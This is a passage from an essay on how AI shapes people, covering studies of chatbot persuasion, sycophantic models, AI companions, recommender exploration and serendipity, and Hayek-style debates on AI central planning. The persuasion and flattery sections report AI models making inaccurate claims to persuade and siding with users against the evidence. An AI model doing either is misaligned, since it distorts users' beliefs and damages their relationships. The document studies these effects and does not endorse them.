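Experiments show that chatbots can change minds, largely by giving reasons. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by nearly 12 points. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. In one of the three studies, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained a month later.

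In these experiments, giving the models personal information about each user added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average, although many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting such information. Telling the models to use plenty of facts and evidence worked much better, making them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive. Under this instruction, the same version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

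This complicates Habermas's contrast between influence that works through reasons and influence that doesn't. Iris can in principle contest each of the chatbot's 25 claims, but hardly anyone will check that many after a nine-minute chat. Her parents' arguments about bedtime are worse than the chatbot's but much easier to test. However, the participants were paid adults, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would sit through such dense discussions outside an experiment. The 12 points are therefore not an estimate of a chatbot's effect on a teenager.

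### Flattery

Nearly a third of American teenagers say they have talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious, according to a survey cited in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The Pew Research Center found that 12% turn to chatbots specifically for emotional support or guidance, as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*.

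Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading AI models endorse what a user has done. The models approved of users' actions 49% more often than human advice-givers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Forum users had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post chosen, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

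They then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with either a flattering model or one made less agreeable. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people read about imaginary conflicts. In one of those experiments, it made no difference whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply, so telling Iris that she is talking to a machine may not protect her.

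This may be because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's view, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in an earlier preprint of the research with the same title. A mother hearing about a fight at school would probably ask what the other girl had said. Yet participants trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

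These experiments measured what people intended to do after one conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks. In that study, researchers randomly assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to none, and those with an AI talked to it every other day. If the main finding, given in the title, holds for teenagers, Iris may find her friends harder work after a few weeks with a companion that never disagrees.

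In a recent talk that Boyd quotes, Sandel worried that AI is leading people and their children to "confuse virtual community and human connection for the real thing". *Living with AI Companions* (2026) offers some support. Researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. But the survey can't establish cause, because people whose friendships are fading may turn to a chatbot for that reason, and nearly two thirds of the users didn't answer the second survey.

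### A million and a half conversations

The largest study of real use comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for three ways an AI could leave someone less in charge of her life: by giving her false beliefs, making her moral judgments for her, or taking over decisions that ought to express her own values. To protect privacy, AI models read and graded the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of their grades were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

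Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would still have about 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in under 1% of conversations about software but about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle, where a teenager is most likely to want a companion's advice.

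Most of these figures measure risk rather than harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. In some transcripts, though, people who had sent a partner or relative a message the AI drafted came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Habermas describes almost exactly what they had lost. In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, the central essay of his book, he writes that when people act and judge as moral persons, they assume that "it is our own voice speaking and no other".

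Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when the transcript showed that someone had come to believe something false. Approval fell below average when people had acted on the AI's words and regretted it. Ratings therefore reflected the harm only after users had noticed it, as one would expect when the later self is the judge. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, software that companies use to turn human ratings into a training signal. Its scores did little to encourage or discourage risky replies.

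The study covers single conversations with one company's product, whereas a companion's influence would build up over many conversations. Risky conversations seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but that result comes only from chats that users chose to rate. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models changed, the users changed, or only the mix of users who left ratings changed.

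### A way out of a narrow home

In its summary of the same research, Anthropic says its AI's influence on people's personal lives is helpful in the vast majority of cases and often empowering. The company has an interest in saying so, but the study's low rates are consistent with the claim.

For some children, a chatbot may be the influence they can most easily question. Suppose Nora's parents had told her that lawyers are all crooks and refused to discuss it. A chatbot could explain what lawyers do, suggest what to read and answer her objections for as long as she liked. She could also close it whenever she wanted, but she would have to go on living with her parents. Habermas wants children to be able to examine their upbringing critically, which is hard if they have never heard an alternative. Feinberg would presumably approve too, since Nora would reach adulthood with more opportunities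 open to her.

Deferring to an AI isn't always a loss of freedom. Sharma and colleagues point out that children properly defer to their parents, and that someone who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no less in charge of her life. Losing a skill matters if she needs it to see her situation accurately or to act on her values. By that standard, Iris could safely let software correct her spelling, but letting it write her apologies would be riskier.

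Companies can also fix a model's flattery. Cheng and colleagues made participants more willing to repair a quarrel just by modifying the model, whereas a father who always takes his daughter's side may never change. But users prefer the flattering model, so a company that fixed it might lose customers to one that hadn't.

A narrow-minded parent affects only a few children. If most children in a country confided in the same two or three chatbots, they would escape their parents' prejudices but acquire those of the companies that made the chatbots. A girl in a strict home can see that other families on her street live differently, but she would find it harder to notice a prejudice that every child there had picked up from the same chatbots.

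### Influence that nobody intended

The recommender turned Iris from drawing to gossip without anyone planning it. Her parents didn't choose gossip for her, and no engineer had heard of her. In Kahane's terms, her new taste is unbidden relative to her. It is also nearly unbidden absolutely, because the company chose only a target, such as minutes watched, and not the taste itself.

Habermas's objection seems not to apply here, because Iris has no co-author to resent. If Nora has no grounds to complain about an ear for music she got by chance, it is unclear why Iris has grounds to complain about a taste she got from a statistical pattern.

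But the natural lottery might have made Iris love gossip, drawing or neither, and nobody would have earned more from one result than from another. The recommender favors whichever tastes she might acquire that would keep her watching. Its effects on her are unintended, like the harm from a factory's smoke. Once a doctor has told the factory's owner what the smoke does, though, he is choosing to let it continue. A company that has seen evidence of how its software changes children is in the same position.

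Iris is also worse off than Nora in one way. Nora can ask her parents why they wanted a pianist, and they can explain themselves or apologize. If Iris asks the company why she likes gossip, its most honest answer is that gossip clips raised a metric. Habermas wanted influences on a child to be open to criticism, and criticism has to reach someone who had a reason for the influence. Iris is less likely than Nora to feel that she is living out another person's plan, but she would find it harder to discover what happened to her and to argue with anyone about it.

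Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age if they have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. A toy maker therefore can't defend itself just by showing that it didn't intend to distort children's behavior. The ban may not cover Iris's recommender, however, because losing interest in drawing probably wouldn't count as significant harm.

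Companies could make such influence easier to respond to by telling users what the software is optimized for and letting them change it. At fifteen, Iris could set the recommender to favor whatever she would still be glad to have watched a week later. When she was four, her parents would have to choose the setting for her. Their intentions would then shape her again, but she could ask them about it.

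## Serendipity and unchosen encounters under algorithmic curation

A recommender that favors what Iris will still be glad she saw a week later may serve her existing tastes and never show her the astronomy clip that would have given her a new one. She can't ask for astronomy because she doesn't know she would like it. People often find such things by accident, which is usually called serendipity.

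The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in a letter on January 28, 1754. He had read a tale about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka, who kept making discoveries "by accidents and sagacity, of things which they were not in quest of". *The Travels and Adventures of Serendipity*, by the sociologist Robert K. Merton and Elinor Barber, traces the word's later history. Almost nobody used it for a century. Book collectors then adopted it for lucky finds, and scientists later used it when they argued about how much credit an accidental discovery deserves.

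### Unsought, valuable and recognized

Serendipity occurs when a person finds something valuable that she wasn't looking for and recognizes its value. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mold had contaminated one of his dishes and that the bacteria around it had died. He hadn't been looking for a mold, but it led to penicillin. A less attentive scientist might have thrown the dish away.

Serendipity involves recognising the value of something one wasn't looking for, which distinguishes it from luck, novelty and variety. A woman who inherits a fortune from an unknown uncle is lucky without having to notice anything. A song can be novel without being good, and a playlist of ten genres offers variety even if the listener asked for all ten. Serendipity is also narrower than the unbidden, which includes unwelcome events such as hailstorms.

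No designer can guarantee serendipity, because the finder has to recognize the value of what they find. *Intended, afforded, and experienced serendipity* (Smets, 2025) distinguishes what a designer intends, what a system makes possible, and what a user experiences. A city can put a bookshop on Iris's way home, but she may walk past it looking at her phone.

### What accidents are good for

The plainest benefit is discovery. Iris can search only for things she can describe, so she needs some other way to find the rest.

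Chance encounters can also correct her idea of what she likes. Her past choices show what she liked best among the things she had come across, which may be a small and odd sample. By watching a clip about comets that she didn't look for, she can find out whether she has been wrong about her own tastes.

Chance also brings together people who would not have chosen each other. In a lecture transcribed in Carnegie Council's *#Republic* (2017), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked his audience to consider how many of their jobs, friends and partners came from chance meetings. He praised the writer Jane Jacobs for her description of city streets, where people may turn a corner and meet someone they would never have chosen to see.

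Sunstein's best evidence comes from American appeals courts, which randomly assign judges to panels of three. Republican appointees cast liberal votes about 38% of the time in ideologically controversial cases and Democratic appointees about 51%, a gap of 13 points. When judges sit only with appointees of their own party, the gap often grows to between 30 and 40 points. A single appointee of the other party seems to moderate her two colleagues, even though they could outvote her.

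But a judge may not welcome such a colleague. Sunstein wants people to have "unchosen serendipitous, sometimes disliked encounters", as quoted in Harvard Magazine's *The Internet*. If the judge never comes to value what her colleague says, the encounter isn't serendipity, though it may still be good for the people whose cases she decides. Sunstein's argument about democracy therefore supports unwelcome encounters as well as pleasant surprises.

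### How a recommender explores

Most recommender systems rank items by predicted response. For each clip, the software uses what Iris did with similar clips to estimate how likely she is to finish it, then puts the most likely ones first.

Suppose software recommends clips to a viewer on only two topics, drawing and astronomy, and her tastes stay fixed. She would finish 50% of drawing clips and 60% of astronomy clips. The software has shown her hundreds of drawing clips but only four about astronomy, all on an evening when she was tired and finished just one. So it estimates 50% for drawing and 25% for astronomy, and ranks drawing first every time. Since it never shows her astronomy again, it never collects the evidence that would correct its astronomy estimate.

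Exploration means sometimes showing items whose appeal is uncertain. Suppose the company reserves 10% of the clips for a topic that the software picks by the equivalent of a coin toss. Five clips in every hundred will then be about astronomy. After *n* more of them, the estimate for astronomy will on average be about

(1 + 0.6*n*) / (4 + *n*),

which reaches 50% when *n* is 10. At five per hundred, that takes about 200 clips. Astronomy then moves to the top, and Iris sees 95 astronomy clips and five drawing clips in every hundred.

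The table shows how many clips she would finish per hundred. The second row shows the number if the low estimate had been right all along.

| Iris's real taste for astronomy | No exploration | 10% exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes 60% | 50 | 59.5, after the ranking changes |
| Finishes 25% | 50 | 48.75 |

With exploration, she finishes about one fewer clip per hundred if the estimate was right and nine or ten more if it was wrong. More sophisticated software explores the topics it has least evidence about, so it would show her astronomy sooner and stop sooner if she disliked it.

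The company finds Iris a better topic through this kind of exploration, but her evenings don't become more varied. She has gone from seeing almost nothing but drawing to seeing almost nothing but astronomy. The company explores to improve its predictions, so it has less reason to continue once they are good.

Popularity can distort recommendations in a similar way. PsyPost describes a simulation in which one recommender treated high engagement as proof of quality, without accounting for how its own earlier recommendations had driven that engagement by making the items familiar.

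### What people listen to

Music streaming provides some of the best data on whether recommendations narrow what people consume. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied more than 100 million users over four weeks in July 2019. They placed each song in a mathematical space, close to songs that people often put on the same playlists, and measured how tightly the songs each person played clustered around their average position. By this measure, someone who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant has more varied taste than someone who plays two Beatles songs.

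For the vast majority of users, the music they found or collected themselves was more varied than what came from radio, personalized playlists and other programmed sources. People whose listening became more varied over a year tended to move away from programmed music.

This doesn't show that recommendations narrow anyone's taste, because people may turn on a personalized playlist precisely when they want more of the same. Anderson and colleagues ran an experiment with 540,000 users, but it compared ways of ordering songs. When the software ranked songs by closeness to a person's past listening instead of by popularity, people with narrow tastes played about 26% more songs and people with broad tastes 10% more. Ranking by similarity therefore increases listening in the short run, but it may not benefit the service in the long run, since users with broad tastes were up to 25 percentage points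 less likely to leave than equally active users with narrow ones.

An experiment with Spotify's podcasts comes closer to showing cause. Some users got recommendations based on their own listening, while others got popular podcasts. Personalization raised podcast listening by about 29% and made each person's podcasts about 12% less varied. But variety across all users rose by about 6%, as people's choices became less like one another's.

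Older ways of finding things by chance weren't always better. *Follow the guides* (2021) compared people's streaming histories with the programs of popular French radio stations. The stations repeated songs more than the streaming users did, though they often played more songs by less popular artists. The paper also found that editors' and algorithms' recommendations could have opposite effects on variety, depending on the type of listener. Lorcan Dempsey, who writes about libraries, thinks the web offers far more chances for happy discoveries than shelves do. He quotes the author Steven Johnson, who finds "vastly more weird, unplanned stuff online" than he ever did in the stacks.

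News may also be less narrow than Sunstein's warnings suggest. A Richmond Fed review of his book cites research showing that online readers only slightly prefer outlets that match their politics, and notes that Sunstein concedes most people don't consume news in a partisan way.

There is less evidence on whether people welcome surprises from a recommender. In a 2019 survey of more than 3,000 users of a Chinese shopping app, Li Chen and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with recommendations they considered serendipitous. But people may call a recommendation serendipitous partly because they are pleased with it. In *What Is Serendipity?* (2025), Binst, Michiels and Smets interviewed users about the experience of serendipity because researchers had been using the word inconsistently.

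### Talking to strangers

People often avoid strangers even when no software comes between them. In the BBC's *The surprising benefits of talking to strangers*, researchers describe asking Chicago commuters to imagine talking to another passenger. Most expected this to be less pleasant than sitting alone or commuting as usual. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to do one of the three, those who talked had the most pleasant journey. Commuters guessed that about 40% of passengers would be willing to talk, yet everyone who tried found a willing neighbor.

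In *Hello, stranger?*, Schroeder, Lyons and Epley ran a larger version of the experiment with 383 train commuters in the London area. On a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant a normal commute, people assigned to talk rated theirs 0.89 on average, compared with 0.35 for those assigned to sit alone and 0.41 for those who did as usual. The talkers also reported learning more. Unlike the Chicago commuters, those in London had expected to enjoy talking more than sitting alone, though they still underestimated how much.

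About 11% of the Londoners assigned to talk dropped out on hearing their instructions, compared with about 1% of those assigned to sit alone, so the remaining talkers may have been unusually willing. The experiment also did not commit anyone to a second conversation. The British Psychological Society suggests that regular commuters may keep quiet because they fear getting stuck with the same person every day.

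Starting the conversation seems to be the main obstacle. In a follow-up with 148 commuters, Schroeder and colleagues asked some to imagine trying to talk to a stranger and others to imagine succeeding. Those who imagined trying expected a less positive commute (0.48) than those who imagined succeeding (1.00).

A sign that someone is willing to talk may not remove this obstacle. In *The Nudge Effect of "Happy to Chat" Badges* (Yen, Jang and colleagues, 2026), 1,738 adults in England looked at pictures of a stranger who wore a "Happy to Chat" badge, a badge with only a smile, or no badge. The "Happy to Chat" badge made the stranger seem friendlier and more trustworthy, but it didn't significantly increase people's intention to start a conversation. The participants were reacting to AI-generated pictures, though, and people might behave differently on a real bench.

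Pairing people directly may work better. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports an experiment with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with an AI designed to be a supportive friend, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, but Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that the students also needed a chance to give support.

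Chatbots may replace meetings that would otherwise have happened. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes an experiment with 12,365 French adults, half of whom had personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days. They enjoyed the conversations, but by the end they reported more loneliness than the control group, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. The effect may differ for people who already have little company. A New York program in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot reported a decline in loneliness.

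### When scientists all look in the same place

Scientists depend on accidents more than most people do. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar and colleagues estimated that 30% to 50% of scientific discoveries are accidental in some sense. If AI tools direct researchers toward questions the tools handle well, fewer researchers may notice something odd elsewhere.

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI and found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Those who went on to lead research did so 1.37 years sooner.

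To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues placed papers in a space where similar ones lie close together. They drew equal-sized samples of papers that used AI and papers that didn't, then measured how far each sample spread. The AI samples were 4.63% less spread out. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were following up one popular result without building on each other's work. The best explanation they found was that AI use was concentrated in areas where data was already plentiful.

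So each scientist has a good reason to use AI even if science as a whole becomes narrower. In the podcast experiment, by contrast, each person's listening became narrower while listening across the population became more varied.

However, AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so the comparison shows that they are more concentrated, not that science as a whole has shrunk by 4.63%. Hao and colleagues also say they can't fully establish cause. Most of their data predates scientists' use of large language models, although the early results for those models look similar.

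*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion. It associates AI use with greater novelty and more citations, and finds that much depends on how researchers use it. When they adapt AI creatively to their own field, their work is especially likely to introduce new objects of study. Both findings could be true, since papers might each combine ideas in a new way and still focus on the same few topics.

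AI that only analyzes existing data would never have encountered Fleming's dish, because nobody had collected that data. Hao and colleagues want AI that helps scientists make new observations and run new experiments. A robot that ran thousands of cultures might produce more useful accidents than Fleming ever saw, if its software flagged the strange dishes instead of discarding them as failures.

### Assistants that do the looking

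When a recommender ranks clips for Iris, she still comes across things as she scrolls. An AI assistant that shops for her can remove even those encounters. If she asks it for a birthday present for her father, it may order a well-reviewed wallet, and she will never pass the secondhand shop that has the record he has wanted for years.

Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, defends a version of such assistants that he calls Choice Engines. They would help people overcome missing information and biases, including neglect of their future selves, while leaving them free to choose otherwise. In a reply, Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that the greatest danger of a Choice Engine is "that it works". One reason to worry is that a person who always gets a good answer has little cause to look around, even though nobody stops her. Sunstein's two proposals therefore partly conflict, because a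 Choice Engine spares people the browsing that produces serendipity.

An AI assistant could also show Iris a wider range of content. In *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues argue that AI agents could match people with content while respecting their privacy and autonomy better than current recommenders do. Iris could tell such an agent to include a few things she would never have searched for, which is hard to request through clicks.

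Nobody seems to have tested how delegating searches to AI for months affects the range of things or people someone comes across. In a 2025 study of how AI models shop, Amine Allouah and colleagues shuffled the products in a mock online store and found that the models favored the top row, though different models preferred different columns. If millions of people used the same model, it could repeatedly pass over the same products for all of them.

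### Can anyone design an accident?

Sunstein thinks that institutions can and should promote unplanned encounters. He contrasts an "architecture of control", in which people filter what reaches them, with an "architecture of serendipity", which includes parks, streets and printed newspapers. In the lecture reported in Harvard Law School's *On Constitution Day, Cass Sunstein deliberates on deliberation*, he called for new institutions to promote serendipity. He has also suggested that platforms could show opposing views to users, perhaps only to those who opt in.

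According to the same report, he values these encounters for being "random and unpurposeful". But if a company shows Iris a clip about comets because it expects the surprise to do her good, the encounter has a purpose, and somebody chose it. Smets calls this difficulty the paradox of artificial serendipity. *Towards a taxonomy for designing serendipity in personalized news feeds* includes a category called "hyper-personalized serendipity", which sounds much like ordinary recommendation.

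Sunstein can reply that designers don't have to choose the particular encounters. A planner who puts benches in a park makes meetings more likely without deciding who will meet. Similarly, the company decided that the software would pick 10% of clips by coin toss, but nobody chose astronomy. In Kahane's terms, a clip that an editor selects is unbidden relative to Iris, while one picked by coin toss is close to absolutely unbidden.

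An encounter can usually lead to discovery even if someone else arranged it, as long as the person who has it didn't seek it out. If a librarian leaves a book about comets where Iris will see it, Iris still wasn't looking for it and can learn just as much from it as if she had found it by chance.

Correcting a viewer's tastes takes more than surprise. If software picks a surprising clip because it predicts she will like it, the clip is a poor test of the software's guess about her tastes. A clip picked at random, or by a friend with quite different tastes, is a better test because the choice doesn't rest on that guess.

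Ties to other people can also be valuable when someone else arranges them. In the texting experiment, researchers arranged every pair, and the students still became less lonely. The experiment didn't compare random partners with carefully matched ones, so matching might have worked even better. But an app that matched Iris only with people like her would introduce her to fewer people she would never have picked, and meeting such people was the benefit Jacobs valued.

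Some discoveries can't be planned. Before 1928 no one knew what Fleming's mold could do, so no one could have put it in his dish for that reason. A laboratory can give its scientists time to follow up odd results, but it can't choose which ones will matter.

Trust can also depend on nobody having arranged a meeting. Suppose Iris befriends a girl on a train and later learns that the ticketing app seated them together because passengers who make friends travel more. The friendship is real, and she may be glad of it. Still, she has reason to wonder what else the app has arranged, as she wouldn't if they had met by chance.

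The company could avoid much of this by telling passengers how it assigns seats. For recommenders, INSEAD Knowledge's *In Support of Serendipity* goes further and proposes letting users choose how much unrelated content they see. Iris could then set the share of random clips to 10%, or to zero in the week before an exam.

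## Planned and spontaneous social order when AI can plan

Iris can set the share of random clips in her feed, but she has no such setting for her city. The number of bakeries, the rent on a two-room flat and the length of the evening traffic jam result from what hundreds of thousands of people do, and nobody chose them. A pattern that arises without a designer is a spontaneous order. English is another example, since its speakers built it up over centuries without a plan. A made order, such as a bus timetable or an army, is one that somebody designed for a purpose.

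Spontaneous orders don't fit neatly into Kahane's distinction. Rents, for example, depend entirely on human choices, so they aren't absolutely unbidden, yet no one chose their level. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known case for leaving such things undesigned. He thought no planner could know enough to do better, an argument that doesn't rely on gifts or gratitude.

### Knowledge that nobody holds in one place

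In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argues that the problem of finding the best use of resources would be "purely one of logic" if someone knew every resource and everything people wanted, but nobody does. Experts can gather scientific knowledge, but much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat will soon come free. Such knowledge quickly goes out of date, and planners would lose much of it by turning it into statistics, which lump together things that differ in place or quality.

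Prices let people use one another's knowledge without collecting it. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, and a can maker uses less of it, though its managers may never hear about the mine. Other firms switch to substitutes, whose prices also rise, so people who have never thought about tin adjust too. Hayek compared these firms to an engineer watching a few dials. He believed people would have celebrated the price system as a triumph of the human mind if somebody had invented it. He also thought people had "stumbled upon" it and were still far from making the best use of it, and he didn't think it worked perfectly or was the best system imaginable.

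### From Mises to Lange's computer

Hayek was joining an argument that the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises had started in 1920. It went roughly like this:

1. Mises argued that if the state owns all the land, factories and machines, nobody trades them, so they have no market prices. Planners then can't tell whether a steel bridge would cost society more than a concrete one, because they have no common unit for comparing steel, concrete and labor.
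2. In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered that a planning board could set prices itself, by trial and error. If steel ran short, the board would raise its price, and if steel piled up, the board would lower it.
3. Hayek replied that Lange had assumed the hard part away. A board would need to know what people want and what resources exist, and much of the work of a market consists in finding this out.
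4. In the 1960s Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". A computer, he thought, could solve the equations in less than a second.

The Soviet Union came close to trying something like this. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a national planning network in 1962, and the CIA set up a task force to study the threat. The Soviet authorities balked at the cost, over a trillion dollars in today's money, so nobody found out whether it would work.

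Lange's remark about the computer treats planning as a problem of calculation, but a planner faces at least four obstacles, and AI could remove some of them without removing the others:

1. Computing a good plan from the known facts.
2. Collecting the facts before they go out of date.
3. Eliciting what people know but can't put into words, or would rather hide.
4. Knowing wants that people form only when they have to choose.

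### Computing a plan

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, use a mathematical model of a firm to show how computing power favors central control. Imagine a chain of N cafés, each with its own manager. Either headquarters owns them all, or each manager owns hers. When headquarters runs cafés together, each manager's effort is worth λ times as much, perhaps because one café's spare milk can go to another. A manager who owns her café could leave the chain and still get a share α of what her effort adds when she works with headquarters. This gives her a reason to make the effort. Headquarters can keep track of only K cafés at a time. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is certain to produce more whenever

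λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of 20 of them, λ has to exceed about 6, so coordination would have to make a manager's effort about six times as valuable. If software lets headquarters keep track of all 100, λ has to exceed only about 1.2. The threshold falls because headquarters can now coordinate every café, even though coordination is no more useful than before.

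A country is much harder to plan than a chain of cafés, partly because planners have to forecast. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), Cass Sunstein argues that AI will struggle to predict events that depend on a vast number of variables, even a coin flip. Drawing on a 1964 essay by Hayek, he expects it to do even worse with systems whose parts influence one another. This is a good reason to distrust a ten-year plan, but a weaker reason to distrust software that revises its plan every minute. Investors in a market can't predict coin flips either. AI has lowered the computing obstacle more than the other three.

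### Collecting the data

In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies moved many decisions from its shops to headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recount that headquarters used software to instruct each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, one of the founders, described the manager's job as "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central staff came to decide what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI can centralize decisions much further. A shopkeeper used to know better than a distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but executives may now be able to learn this from software that processes every receipt.

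Economists in Hayek's tradition answer that Walmart does its planning inside a market. *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) relies on the economist Murray Rothbard's argument that a firm that bakes its own bread can tell whether the bakery is worth keeping only because other firms buy and sell flour, ovens and bread at known prices. A firm that owned the whole economy would have no outside prices, which is the position Mises described.

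Rothbard's argument explains why the success of large firms doesn't show that anyone could plan everything. But it leaves room for far more planning than we have now. One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay objected that an economy can become much more centralized without becoming completely planned.

AI can also move knowledge out of headquarters. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, observes that a franchise's head office often has the knowledge that is hardest to copy, such as how to run a supply chain, while the local manager follows a manual. AI could give the owner of a single restaurant the demand forecasts that only chains could once afford. Goldfarb sees no specific reason in their paper why AI would stay in a few hands. If he is right, AI gives planners more knowledge but also makes it easier for people to manage without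 them.

### What people can't say, or won't

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who meets a local business owner about a loan and senses that something is wrong. She couldn't list the cues that made her suspicious. A model could learn from recordings of such meetings, but someone would first have to decide what to record, and might leave out cues such as the handshake.

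This argument is weaker than it looks. Polanyi also thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill, and cars now drive themselves. The essay replies that driving is mostly seeing and moving, whereas lending requires understanding people. That may be true, but a bank's software only has to predict whether a business owner will repay, not understand him as the manager does, and it can learn from records of thousands of earlier loans. Another Cosmos Institute reader remarked that forecasts about what AI will stay bad at have done poorly over the past ten years.

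A better argument is that central planning may give people less reason to acquire local knowledge. In the café model, a manager has more reason to learn her neighbors' tastes if she owns her café than if headquarters owns everything, because she would keep some of the benefit if she left the chain. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarizes a similar argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. People who study something for their own purposes also add to the general knowledge that everyone uses. If AI agents make that effort unnecessary, people learn less, and society's stock of useful knowledge could gradually disappear. Such a collapse is a theoretical possibility that nobody has observed. But a planner who captured everything shopkeepers know this year might find that they had learned much less by the next.

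People also hide what they know. If a city asks residents how badly they need a parking permit, nearly all will say they need one very badly. Economists have found ways around this, such as the sealed-bid second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a permit is worth $300 to Omar. He does best to bid $300, because if he bids more, he may end up paying more than the permit is worth to him. If he bids less, he won't pay any less when he wins, and he may lose a permit he would gladly have bought.

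*Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) uses auctions and elections to show that information can be spread among many people while one center does the computing. This supports the case for central planning, but it also partly supports Hayek, because Omar is honest about his valuation only because he may have to pay, so the planner has had to bring back a kind of price. A planner could instead infer what Omar wants from his behavior, but Omar might behave differently once he knew this. For example, a family that wanted a larger flat could search online for cribs to make it seem they were expecting a baby.

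### Wants that form in the choosing

Some knowledge doesn't exist until people act. Davidson quotes the economist Lynne Kiesling, who doubts that people asked out of the blue could say what they would pay for a can of sparkling water. They find out at the airport, where the fountain is free and the can costs $1.99, or after a five-mile walk on a hot day. Davidson admits that software can handle this case fairly well, since it can learn from past sales that thirsty people buy more water.

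New products are harder to plan. In 1979 Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman over his colleagues' objections, even though the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data about what people said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, since people came to want it partly because it existed. In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) conclude more generally that better computing cannot replace the discovery that happens when firms compete.

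Davidson believes that AI can't make such discoveries because it relies on old data, while entrepreneurs anticipate the future. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now that AI systems have proved new theorems. But a computer can check a proof, whereas only customers could show that they wanted a Walkman.

An AI planner could run the same test, putting a thousand Walkmans in the shops, and could run many more like it than Sony did. It would have more trouble reproducing the disagreement. Morita could go ahead when nearly everyone else thought he was wrong, and rivals could have tried the idea if Sony had refused. If a single planner turns an idea down, nobody else can try it. The planner could set aside some money for ideas it expects to fail, much as a recommender can set aside 10% of its clips for random topics. It could also avoid the problem in a way few people would call a success,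 by changing people's wants to suit whatever it supplied, as the recommender did when it led Iris to like gossip.

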